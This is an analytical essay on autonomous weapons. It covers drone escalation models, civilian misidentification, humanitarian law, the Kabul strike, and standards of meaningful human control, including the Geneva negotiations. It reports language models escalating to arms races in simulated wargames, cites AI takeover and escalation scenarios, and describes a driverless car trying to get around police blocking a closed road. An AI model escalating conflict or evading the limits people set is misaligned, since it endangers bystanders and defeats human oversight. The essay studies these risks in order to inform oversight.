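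The machine still has some advantages. If it can aim and fire two seconds faster than a soldier, it can let the car come 28 metres closer before deciding. It can also drive out to meet the car, so that the driver has to stop or hit the machine well away from the soldiers. Both give the driver more chances to turn back, but a driver whose brakes had failed would still look like an attacker.

Adversaries would also adapt to a machine that always waits. Once they learned they could walk up to it safely, they could disable or steal it. The army would then have to accept the losses or shorten the wait, and shortening the wait would bring back the need to judge intent.

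### Two machines that misread each other

Suppose two armies face each other across a ceasefire line, each with armed drones protecting a post full of soldiers. Wind pushes one drone across the line. A side loses 20 if it fires when the other would have held fire, because it starts a fight, and 100 if it holds fire while the other fires. If both fire, each loses 40, and if both hold fire, neither loses anything.

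If p is the probability that the other side is about to fire, the expected loss is 20 + 20p from firing and 100p from holding. Firing is better once p exceeds 25%. Although neither army wants a fight, the drone that drifted may estimate a 40% chance that the other drone has interpreted the drift as an attack and will shoot. At that estimate, it should shoot first. The other drone can make the same calculation. Both sides holding fire is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both sides firing. Which one occurs depends on each drone's estimate of what the other expects.

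The result changes if the drones have nobody to protect and the loss from being fired on is only 10. Holding fire is then better whatever the value of p. Expendable machines could therefore make a ceasefire line safer, as long as they aren't guarding anyone.

Several recent papers describe similar dangers on a larger scale, using arguments and scenarios rather than observations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that conflict could escalate as automated systems interact with people who have incomplete information, even if no AI decides to start a conflict. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares opposing autonomous weapons to trading programs, whose reactions to one another can crash a market within minutes. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), leaders program tough border policies into their drones during negotiations,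 and each boundary violation then triggers a deeper one. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) expects misidentified targets to make proxy wars more dangerous, but adds that AI could improve early warning and crisis management.

The experimental evidence comes mostly from language models playing governments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which AI agents ran eight nations. Arms races developed quickly even from a neutral start, and all five models tested showed some escalation when peaceful options were available. Because AI ran every nation, the study can't show whether people would have done better. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) cites other work that compared language models with people. The models were often more aggressive than people in military simulations and made inconsistent decisions in crises.

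The models in that research are now at least two years old, and choosing a national policy is very different from interpreting another drone's movements. The design of a simulation may also affect how aggressively its players behave. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests language models on targeting decisions in a simulated conflict, with a scenario and actions based on military precedent. It argues that a simulation's level of abstraction influences how much moral judgement it involves. A model's choice of "invade" from a short menu may therefore reveal little about how it would behave in a more realistic crisis.

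*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls for safeguards that give people time to verify and deliberate before any irreversible action. But armies also have reasons to remove that time. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* quotes Alex Wang, then head of Scale AI, predicting that AI agents will take an army from first strike to victory before a weaker enemy understands what is happening. If both sides at the ceasefire line believed that, the loss from being struck first might rise from 100 to 400. The probability of attack at which each drone fires would then fall from 25% to about 5%, so it would fire even if it estimated a 94% chance that the other would hold.

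## Bystanders: recognising people who are not part of the fight

A drone over a town in a war zone will mostly film people shopping, mending roofs and driving to work. Unlike teammates, these bystanders have no agreed signals to give the drone, and they often don't know it is there.

Even bystanders who see the drone may not know how to show that they are not a threat. They may look like lookouts if they stand still, or seem to be hiding if they go indoors. They also have a much wider range of goals than fighters. Engineers can list most of the ways to attack a convoy, but not all the reasons a person might stop beside a road, so a goal recogniser's list of possible goals is most likely to omit the correct one when the person is a bystander.

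A bystander can't appeal to the person who launched the weapon either. According to *International Committee of the Red Cross position on autonomous weapon systems* (2020), such a weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", and its user doesn't choose or even know the specific target.

### One fighter in a hundred

Suppose a camera films 1,000 people in a town, and 10 of them are fighters. A classifier catches 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average it flags 9.5 fighters and 49.5 of the other 990 people, so only about 16% of the people it flags are fighters. A commander who hears that the classifier is "95% accurate" could easily assume that the figure is 95%.

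The figure is so low because fighters make up a small share of the population, known as the base rate. Reducing false alarms would raise the figure much more than catching every fighter, which would only raise it from 16% to 17%.

| Share of civilians wrongly flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a fighter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 49.5 | 9.5 | 16% |
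| 1% | 9.9 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 9.5 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5 | 99% |

Even if the false alarm rate were cut to 1%, a flagged person would still be slightly more likely to be a civilian than a fighter. To reach the 99% threshold used earlier for a decision to fire, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 10,000. Testers would have to show it about 30,000 civilians without a false alarm to be 95% confident that it met that limit.

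The same classifier would do far better in a trench system where 900 of the 1,000 people are fighters. It would flag 855 fighters and 5 civilians, so more than 99% of the people it flagged would be fighters. Good results at the front are therefore poor evidence that a system will do well in a town. The civilians in the trenches are no safer, though, because each still has a 5% chance of being flagged.

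The classifier is also much more reliable when it doesn't flag someone than when it does. Of the 941 people in the town it doesn't flag, an average of only 0.5 are fighters. It would be a terrible way to decide whom to shoot, but a patrol could reasonably use it to decide whom to stop watching.

A second look helps if its mistakes are independent of those made in the first. About 9 fighters and 2.5 civilians would then be flagged both times, which raises the chance that a person flagged twice is a fighter to 78%. But the mistakes often have a common cause. A farmer who waters his field at night will look just as suspicious the next night, so the second look may flag many of the same civilians again. Even if the mistakes were independent, a month of daily surveillance would flag 79% of the civilians at least once, and an army that kept every flag would have records on most of the town.

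### What the law requires an attacker to know

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, rests on the principle of distinction. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and direct their attacks only at military targets. They may carry out an attack they expect to harm civilians, but only if they take feasible precautions and the expected harm isn't excessive compared with the military advantage.

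Civilians lose their protection from direct attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under guidance the ICRC published in 2009, an act counts as direct participation only if it meets all three criteria, which Schmitt (2012) lists as threshold of harm, direct causation and belligerent nexus. The table shows how far these rules depend on intent.

| Rule | What the attacker has to establish | Does it turn on intent or conduct? |
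| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinction | Whether the person is a combatant | Mostly appearance, if fighters wear uniforms |
| Presumption of civilian status | Whether there is doubt | Neither, because it depends on the attacker's evidence |
| Threshold of harm | Whether the act is likely to harm one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects | The likely effect of conduct |
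| Direct causation | Whether the act itself causes the harm | Conduct and its consequences |
| Belligerent nexus | Whether the act is designed to help one side by harming another | The purpose of the act |
| Surrender | Whether the person has clearly expressed an intention to surrender | Conduct that communicates intent |
| Wounds or sickness | Whether the person is too badly hurt to defend themselves | Physical condition |

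Every Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains the first two criteria for direct participation: the harm must be "objectively likely", and the act must cause it in one step. Someone who plants a mine in a road meets both criteria. Under the guidance, someone who assembles the mine in a workshop doesn't, because another person still has to plant it.

Belligerent nexus is harder to observe. A saboteur and a thief may both dig up an army's telephone cable, one to cut off a headquarters and the other to sell the copper. Both harm the army directly, but only the saboteur acts in support of the other side. The guidance bases this criterion on the objective purpose of the act rather than the person's state of mind, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the saboteur feels about the war. The attacker still has to find out what the digging is for, and footage may not show this,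 as with the farmer and the mine-layer.

Whether a person is taking a direct part in hostilities can also depend on what they believe. The guidance gives the example of a driver who doesn't know his vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb. He isn't taking a direct part, but a driver who knows about the bomb may be, and their driving may look identical.

The guidance also covers people whose continuing role in an armed group is to fight. They can be attacked for as long as they have that role, even while asleep or eating dinner. Their conduct at such times doesn't indicate that they are lawful targets, so the attacker has to rely on intelligence about what they did before.

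Not everyone accepts these criteria. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, contrasts them with the approach of the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*. Two allied armies might therefore need different software to judge the same act.

Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, if an attacker is in doubt about whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". A flag that is right 16% or even 49% of the time clearly leaves doubt.

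The protocol protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", for instance by dropping a rifle and raising both hands. This depends on conduct more than the word "intention" suggests, because a soldier who does this is protected even if he hopes to escape later, as long as he doesn't try. But the rule assumes that he knows someone is there to see the gesture, and a soldier who can't hear the drone above him has no reason to put his hands up.

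Whether a wounded person is still part of the fight depends on whether they can defend themselves, which a camera may not reveal. Human Rights Watch (2012) describes an intruder whom a robot sentry has shot once. The blast may have knocked him over, he may be faking, or he may be seriously hurt, and in each case he would be lying on the ground. The organisation fears that the robot would shoot him again.

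### Does this take a theory of mind?

Guarini and Bello (2012) argue in *Robotic Warfare* that when civilians are present, identifying combatants "frequently requires the attribution of intention". They add that people predict others' emotions and actions partly from their own emotional states, which a machine without emotions can't do.

Human Rights Watch gives the example of a frightened mother who runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. The soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a machine might detect only one person running at it and two people with weapons.

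Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that the law doesn't require anyone to read minds. A surrendering soldier has to make the surrender clear. Where fighters don't wear uniforms, soldiers often have to hold fire until someone does something violent. A machine could do the same by checking whether a person is armed and where the weapon is pointing. Wood adds that some systems can already recognise raised hands and abandoned weapons.

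This reply works well for a gunman aiming at a patrol, but less well for a lookout, a person carrying supplies or someone directing mortar fire by phone, all of whom can be taking a direct part in hostilities. Wood acknowledges that such people are hard to detect, and suggests that a cautious program would treat them as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. A machine could follow that policy without a theory of mind, but until it had that evidence it would have to let the mortar spotter keep directing fire. If an army wants the machine to stop him, Guarini and Bello's argument applies again, because the machine has to distinguish him from a civilian making an ordinary phone call.

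The argument about emotion looks weaker now than it did in 2012. Inverse planning infers goals without simulating feelings, and GPT-5 beat human participants at planting particular beliefs in simulated characters. With a clear view, a current vision-language model could probably recognise the mother's fear, since frightened parents are common in the text and images it was trained on. Telling a toy gun from a real one at 200 metres is a separate problem of perception, and a soldier might fail at it too.

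*The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012), a robotics professor's call for a ban, gives more practical reasons for doubt. Sharkey argued that robots lacked adequate sensors, common sense, and a definition of "civilian" that programmers could turn into code. Cameras and lasers might detect that something was human, but little else. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that dives onto radars, couldn't distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

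The claim about sensors is out of date in good conditions, where software can now recognise weapons, uniforms and many activities. It still holds for a distant person in smoke, or for a van whose contents nobody can see.

A machine learning model does not need a coded definition, because it can learn from labelled examples. But someone has to label them, and people who disagree about whether carrying food to fighters counts as direct participation will label the same video differently. Training the model on their labels would hide the disagreement without resolving it.

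Machines have improved most at common sense. Sharkey expected only limited discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years, and suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable. He added in a footnote that an unexpected breakthrough could change his mind. Language models have at least undermined the idea that machines can't learn everyday facts about why people do things. They haven't shown that a machine running only on a drone's computer can reliably apply those facts to a stranger on an unfamiliar street.

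### The case that machines could do better

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin starts from explanations for war crimes, including revenge, frustration, poor training and pleasure in killing. He argues that a machine won't shoot out of anger and, because it needn't protect itself, can wait when it isn't sure who someone is. It could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. His example is the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

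Arkin describes recognising targets, and people who are wounded or surrendering, as unsolved problems. He expects machines to outperform soldiers only in narrow situations, and "not soon and not easily". He also supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. He and Sharkey both thought that the machines of the time couldn't tell who was a legitimate target, so much of their disagreement is about whether to fund the research or ban it.

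Arkin's proposed "ethical governor" depends on telling civilians from combatants, which is still an unsolved problem. As Human Rights Watch describes it, the system first checks whether an attack breaks any rule, such as the requirement to distinguish combatants from civilians, and whether orders require it. It then estimates the military benefit and the harm to civilians, and allows the attack only if it passes both stages. Sharkey objected that the system relies on other software to determine who is a civilian. If that software labels a civilian a combatant, the governor could apply its rules correctly and still allow an attack on that person.

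Sharkey also criticised the system's "guilt", a number that rises when someone reports a violation and disables the weapon when it gets high enough. He compared this to a thermostat. His complaint about the name is fair, but a weapon that stops firing after too many mistakes could still protect people.

Arkin's best argument is that a robot can wait before using force because it doesn't need to protect itself. Bystanders would benefit from this more than anyone. But the advantage is smaller when the robot is guarding people, as at the checkpoint in the discussion of hostile intent, and it exists only if the army orders the robot to wait.

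Waiting wouldn't reproduce the restraint a soldier might show out of sympathy. Human Rights Watch imagines a child pointing a gun at a robot. Shooting the child might be lawful, but a soldier in the robot's place might think of his own children and try something else. A machine that followed the law more reliably than soldiers could still kill some people a soldier would have spared. Designers could program it not to shoot children, provided it could recognise them.

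Wood compares machines with other weapons as well as with soldiers. In one hypothetical case, an army may lawfully bomb an enemy command centre with five to ten civilians inside, but it also has a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone for a pistol. The bomb would kill everyone, while the drone would probably kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians. Wood argues that the law would require the army to use the drone, because attackers must choose weapons that minimise harm to civilians.

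One objection is that the drone aims at the cleaner, whereas the bomb kills the cleaner as a side effect. Wood answers that the drone isn't an agent, so the only attack is the commander's, and the commander is attacking the command centre in both cases. This answer does little to justify the cleaner's death, but the comparison of deaths is persuasive if the alternative is the bomb. It doesn't apply in a market street that no commander could lawfully bomb. The alternative there is often not to attack, and a drone that mistakes mops for rifles would kill people who would otherwise have lived.

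Another approach is to have the machine recognise only what it must not attack. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, calls this "minimally-just autonomy", in which a weapon learns to avoid protected objects and people who signal surrender. This seems well worth adding to any weapon, because the software can only call off an attack on a target that someone else has already chosen. It would help a hospital with a red cross on its roof, but most bystanders carry no such sign.

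### The white Corolla

On 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla and killed ten civilians, three men and seven children. Human observers had followed the car for about eight hours.

They had reason to be afraid. Three days earlier, an attack at the airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie said in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021) that commanders had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike. A recurring detail was that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Corolla.

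Up to six drones were watching a compound that the military linked to ISIS-K when a white Corolla arrived at 8:52 a.m. Its driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American humanitarian organisation, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* gives ordinary explanations for much of what the drones filmed.

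| What the observers saw | What they took it for | The likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A white Corolla | The car in the intelligence reports | The most common kind of vehicle in Afghanistan |
| A man handing over a bag | A match with how ISIS-K had attacked the airport | Ahmadi's boss giving him a laptop bag |
| Large containers | Explosives | Water for Ahmadi's home, which had an erratic supply |
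| A fireball after the missile hit | A bomb in the car going off | A propane tank behind the car |

The Corolla reached Ahmadi's home, about three kilometres from the airport, at 4:51 p.m. A man walked up to it, and the observers took him for a fellow conspirator. The missile struck two minutes later.

McKenzie stressed that this "was not a rushed strike", but also said there had been no time to learn the normal pattern of life around the car. Both statements can be true, because more hours of the same video were of little use to people who didn't know whose office the car kept visiting. The military learned only afterwards that the office belonged to Nutrition and Education International, an aid group.

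A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how eight hours of watching can make observers more confident without making them better informed. Suppose one car in 1,000 in Kabul is carrying a bomb, and a bomber's car is 50 times as likely as any other to visit the compound. A visit then raises the probability of a bomb from 0.1% to about 5%. If bombers always use white Corollas, and one in five other cars is a white Corolla, seeing that the car is a white Corolla raises the probability to 20%. The car then makes six ordinary stops. If innocent drivers make such stops just as often as bombers do, the probability should stay at 20%, but observers who count each stop as doubling the odds will end up 94% sure.

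The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and found no violation of law. The Intercept (2021) reported that Lieutenant General Sami Said, who wrote the report, didn't share the specific intelligence that had led drone operators to Ahmadi. The strike team believed it was acting in self-defence against an imminent threat, so the lawfulness of the strike depended on what the team could reasonably believe. The strike could therefore have been lawful even if every important belief about the car was wrong.

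The strike supports Arkin's criticism of human judgement, because scenario fulfilment occurred even on a clear day with six drones, but it gives less support to his remedy. A machine that started from the same intelligence and counted each stop as new evidence would have reached the same 94%, only faster. Its designers could have prevented this by giving it a realistic estimate of how often innocent drivers pick up bags, but someone would have had to collect that information in Kabul.

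Software might have helped more with finding the children. The strike team reported two adult men at the scene, but a later review of the footage found partly hidden figures moving in the compound. Detecting a figure doesn't require inferring intent, so a program that searched every frame for people and warned the team before the strike might have saved lives, even without any information about who Ahmadi was. The investigation recommended reviewing how teams check for civilians before a strike and introducing procedures against confirmation bias.

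### Pedestrians and driverless cars

Autonomous systems have operated around bystanders far more on city streets than in combat. A pedestrian and a driverless car have few signals in common, and the pedestrian may step out without looking at the car. Researchers can usually find out within seconds whether a prediction of what the pedestrian will do was right.

For *PIE* (2019), Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues built a dataset from driving footage and asked people to judge whether each pedestrian wanted to cross the road. Their model agreed with those judgements 79% of the time. They distinguished wanting to cross from actually crossing, because someone who wants to cross may wait for a gap that never comes. As in the moving-dot experiment, though, they used human viewers' judgements as the "correct" intention.

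*Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2021) tested how well models could predict, from about half a second of video, whether a pedestrian would start crossing the road one to two seconds later. The paper's own model was right 87% of the time on footage from the PIE dataset. On an older dataset called JAAD, it was right 85% of the time when the test included everyone in view, many of them far away and not about to cross. Its accuracy fell to 58% when the test covered only people near the road whose behaviour the researchers had labelled in detail. Later models have scored higher, but the gap shows how including many easy cases can make a predictor look good. An army could be misled in the same way if it tested its classifier mostly on people going about everyday errands.

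A car can be safe without predicting every pedestrian correctly. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). This is strong evidence that machines can move among bystanders more safely than people do, at least where Waymo operates.

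The same article describes a different kind of failure. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A human driver would normally guess that the officers had a reason for blocking the lanes and stay behind them. The Waymo car may have detected every vehicle correctly and still treated the patrol cars as slow traffic. In a war zone, soldiers at a roadblock could shoot the passengers of a vehicle that tried to pass them.

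Much of this transfers to military vehicles that have no weapons. A supply truck in a village has to detect people, predict where they will be in a few seconds and avoid hitting them, as a Waymo car does. The roads will be worse, and some people may try to stop the truck. But the truck can treat everyone alike, because it shouldn't run over anyone, fighter or civilian, just to deliver supplies.

A weapon has to distinguish fighters from bystanders, whereas a car can treat them the same. If a car brakes for a woman who stays on the pavement, its passengers lose a few seconds, but a weapon that mistakes her for a fighter may kill her. When a car is unsure, its caution also protects everyone on the street, while an army may see holding fire as a danger to its own soldiers. Waymo's 82% is therefore good evidence that machines can avoid harming bystanders in general, but almost no evidence that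 they can pick out the ten fighters among a thousand people.

Waymo could also compare its cars with a record of human crashes. Arkin's claim that machines could outperform soldiers needs a similar baseline, but neither Arkin nor Sharkey gives a figure for how often soldiers mistake civilians for fighters. An army could start to measure this by showing soldiers and machines the same footage of people whose roles it already knew. The footage would have to include people like Ahmadi, whose attackers learned his role only after killing him.

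## What makes a human a meaningful partner in a lethal decision

People watched Zemerai Ahmadi's car for eight hours before deciding to launch the Kabul strike, which killed ten civilians. That decision would have met a standard that required only human involvement. Lawyers, campaigners and armed forces have proposed at least five standards, which differ in what the person must know, when they must decide and whether they must be able to stop the weapon.

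### In, on or out of the loop

The simplest standard describes the person's place in the "loop" of finding a target and attacking it. Human Rights Watch set out the usual three categories in 2012. With a human in the loop, a weapon attacks only on a person's command. With a human on the loop, it can select and attack targets itself, but a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without human input.

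Suppose a gun guarding a base detects an object flying towards it, and the soldier on duty has fallen asleep. The gun won't fire if the soldier is in the loop, but it will if the soldier is on the loop, because nobody has stopped it.

A rule that requires a human in the loop is fairly easy to check, since an inspector can see whether the weapon fires without a command. But a software update could change the weapon's behavior overnight. The case for having a person only supervise the weapon, or play no part in the decision to fire, is strongest against incoming missiles, which may arrive before anyone can authorize a response.

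The main objection is that these categories leave out what the person understands. A category may also apply to only part of an attack. A Ukrainian pilot who picks a target and then loses the radio link is in the loop when choosing the target but out of it for the last 16 seconds of the flight. The Defense Science Board made a similar complaint about levels of autonomy.

### Control, judgment and command

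The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to deal with the first of these problems. It argued that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, doesn't really control the weapon. The strength of this standard is that it requires humans to have real, informed influence over each use of force, so an army can't satisfy it with a formality.

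Critics reply that nobody has defined how much control is meaningful. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), the United States regards any fixed threshold as arbitrary because missions and weapons differ so much. A rigid requirement could also force operators to control weapons manually at all times, even when threats are moving fast. That worry seems exaggerated, since few supporters of the standard want to ban ordinary shells, which no one steers after firing. But they still have to explain how much control is enough.

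The US standard comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, updated in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Judgment differs from control. A commander who studies a stretch of sea, decides that only warships are there and launches a weapon that nobody can recall has exercised judgment but has no control after the launch.

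The case for this wording is its flexibility. The Lieber Institute gives the example of a system that shoots down drones, which may need less human input at the time of use than a weapon circling over a city. The US also argues that the law of war already requires human judgment, that fixed rules would handicap forces whose enemies ignore them, and that people remain accountable in any case. One objection is that the army using the weapon also decides how much human judgment is appropriate, and is likely to accept less when it is losing.

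Many states in the United Nations talks prefer "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which would apply from a weapon's design through its use. "Context-appropriate" keeps some of the flexibility of the US approach. Requiring both judgment and control excludes a commander who judges well but can't affect what happens next, and an operator who has an off switch but doesn't know when to use it. However, a government could argue that very little control is appropriate in a fast battle.

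Hepworth and colleagues' alternative, meaningful human command, builds on mission command. Armies already hold commanders responsible for subordinates they can't see or steer, and the same arrangement might cover machines. But it would lose a safeguard, because a machine doesn't have a human subordinate's duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order and can't be deterred by the threat of a court punishing it for obeying one. The arrangement also depends on the machine understanding the commander's intent.

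### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define what makes control meaningful. They started from a theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for what they do when it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. They adapted this into two conditions for a system that includes both machines and people:

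- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and how it may affect the world, and recognises that others can rightly hold them to account.

Suppose a commander orders a drone to stop people from mining a road, and the drone attacks anyone who digs there at night. On Monday it kills a mine-layer. It would have attacked a farmer opening a ditch in the same way, because it responded only to the digging and not to the commander's reason for the attack, which was the mine. So the system failed the tracking condition on Monday, even though nobody innocent died.

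Tracking therefore depends on what a system would have done if the reasons had been different, which a list of successful strikes can't show. Testers would have to change the reason while keeping the appearance much the same, for example by filming farmers opening ditches and soldiers burying dummy mines with the same spades.

To pass that test, the drone has to understand that the commander's order was about mines rather than digging, and it has to work out why the digger is digging. The technical problem of inferring intent is therefore part of the ethical standard. If no part of the system can tell a farmer from a mine-layer, the commander doesn't have meaningful control over whom it kills, however carefully the order is worded. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a machine can't learn from behaviour alone what counts as a sensible aim, so the commander's control also depends on assumptions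 that engineers made months earlier.

Some weapons need much less understanding. A gun that fires at missiles over an empty sea has to distinguish missiles from aircraft, but it doesn't have to infer anyone's intent. It could satisfy tracking without a human in the loop, whereas a drone that a pilot steers by hand could fail to satisfy it if the pilot's screen shows only a grey shape with a spade.

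This result is the account's main attraction, because it focuses on what happens to the person on the ground. The main objection comes from people who believe that only a human should ever decide to kill another human. They will find the account too permissive, since a good enough machine could satisfy tracking on its own. Their objection doesn't depend on how well machines perform.

Tracking also leaves open whose reasons count. A weapon could perfectly follow the wishes of a commander who wanted to empty a village. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rule this out by requiring that the reasons be moral, but designers, commanders and legislators may disagree about which reasons are moral.

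Tracing faces a different problem because knowledge is spread among many people. An engineer may know that the drone misidentifies one object in ten in fog, while the commander knows that local farmers water their fields at night. Neither can foresee what the drone will do on a foggy night in the irrigation season. Training could give the commander enough of the engineer's knowledge to foresee this, at least for a single drone.

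Meaningful human involvement is harder when a weapon is a network of many sensors and programs. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the parts that find, check and attack a target can all change from one attack to the next. The people accountable for an attack may not know in advance which combination they will have to answer for.

### Approving each strike in seconds

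Most of these accounts share four conditions. The person must understand the situation and the system, have time to think, be able to change the outcome and bear responsibility for it. Each condition is of little use without the others. An officer with all day to decide can't find a machine's mistakes if the only evidence is the machine's own summary, and finding a mistake doesn't help if the officer can't stop the weapon.

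The best-known example of rapid approval is Lavender, an AI system that Israel's military used in Gaza from October 2023. The Lieber Institute describes reports that Lavender generated tens of thousands of potential human targets, that operators often spent about twenty seconds on each, and that about 10% were errors. The magazine *+972*, which broke the story in 2024, reported that officers mainly used the time to check that the target was a man. Israel's military replied that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

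Suppose a list has 100 names, ten of them wrong. An officer who approves them all will be wrong 10% of the time. An officer who rejects one name in ten at random will, on average, have the same error rate, so the rejection rate alone doesn't show whether an officer can tell right names from wrong ones. Suppose instead that an officer has separate information, such as a recent report from someone who knows the neighbourhood, and can use it to reject half of the wrong names and only 5% of the right ones. About 90 names remain, five of them wrong, so the error rate falls to 5.5%.

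To measure whether its officers catch mistakes, an army could add names it knows to be wrong to the target list and count how many the officers reject. Officers who check only that each target is a man would catch only the mistakes that involve women.

Even when a machine identifies targets quickly, the time available to review each one depends largely on how many people the army assigns and how many targets it insists on striking that day. The Washington Post reported that US forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, according to Martyshchenko. One officer reviewing them all in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. Fifty officers splitting the targets and working around the clock would have about 72 minutes for each.

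The officer who approves a name in twenty seconds formally satisfies the fourth condition, because the log records who approved it. But the commander who set that pace had more power over the result and deserves more of the blame.

### Setting the bounds hours earlier

A commander can decide at six in the morning that a weapon may attack tanks in a certain valley until noon. This leaves time to study the valley and consult a lawyer, and it is clear who gave permission. The ICRC has proposed such limits on the type of target and on the area, duration and scale of an attack.

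The weakness is that conditions in the valley may change. Suppose it is empty of civilians at six, and there is a 2% chance each hour that some will arrive. By noon there is an 11% chance that civilians are there. If the commander insisted on 99% confidence that the valley was empty, the permission would have to expire after half an hour. Over open sea, where a fishing boat might turn up once in several days, the permission could last an hour or more under the same standard.

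The ten drones sent against Russian positions near Bakhmut show how loose such bounds can be. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes their maker: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". People chose the area, but nobody made any decision about the two soldiers who died. If one of them had been trying to surrender, the drones would still have attacked him.

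Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international law governs human decisions and so misses this kind of killing. That seems too strong for Bakhmut, where choosing the area was a human decision that a court could examine. The argument works better for systems that adapt to their surroundings in ways their makers can't foresee, because the person who sets the bounds can't know what they are permitting.

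Bounds set early can still give a person more influence than approvals given in seconds. The commander of the valley has time, knowledge and clear responsibility, and loses only the power to respond to late changes. A radio link for calling the weapon back would restore some of that power, as would software that holds fire when it detects something the commander had assumed would not be there, such as a bus. Such software tracks the commander's reason for setting the bounds.

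### Supervising many machines at once

Suppose one operator supervises 40 armed drones, each of which proposes a strike every ten minutes on average. The operator receives 240 proposals an hour but can review only 120 if each review takes 30 seconds.

The other 120 strikes don't happen if the operator is in the loop, but go ahead unreviewed if the operator is on the loop. The screen, the drones and the operator's skill are the same in both cases, so the army's choice of default determines what happens to half of the targets. Keeping the operator in the loop seems safer, but a commander who sees 120 strikes waiting may weaken that safeguard by telling the operator to spend 15 seconds on each.

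The drones could instead refer only doubtful cases to the operator. If they referred one proposal in ten, the operator would review 24 an hour, with two and a half minutes for each. This is probably the best use of the operator's time, but it depends on the drones' confidence being well calibrated. A drone that is confidently wrong about a farmer won't refer the case, so the operator won't see the worst mistakes. The operator could catch some of them by also reviewing a random sample of the confident cases before the drones fire.

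Responsibility is hardest to assign when one operator supervises 40 drones. It seems unfair to blame the operator for a strike that went ahead while they were looking at another drone. The person who decided that one operator was enough had time to think and could have changed the outcome. If that person also understood how the drones fail, they come closest to meeting the tracing condition.

### The talks in Geneva

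Governments have discussed these standards mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept a "rolling text" of the drafts.

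In September 2025 Brazil read a statement on behalf of 42 states, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The states called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said they were ready to begin. A state could support this procedural statement while still disagreeing with parts of the text.

At the session in March 2026, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The change is substantive because a person can exercise judgment and care before a launch without having any way to stop the weapon afterwards.

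The experts' final report, adopted in early September, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) cites a later Washington Post report that the United States and Russia had forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. Tan (2026), in a Chinese-language report for the news agency Xinhua, writes that the two delegations also removed requirements for systems to work predictably and reliably.

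These deletions directly affect the working conditions. Without the review requirement, the text no longer addresses approvals made within seconds. A person also can't foresee the effects of an unpredictable system. Even so, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the final text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

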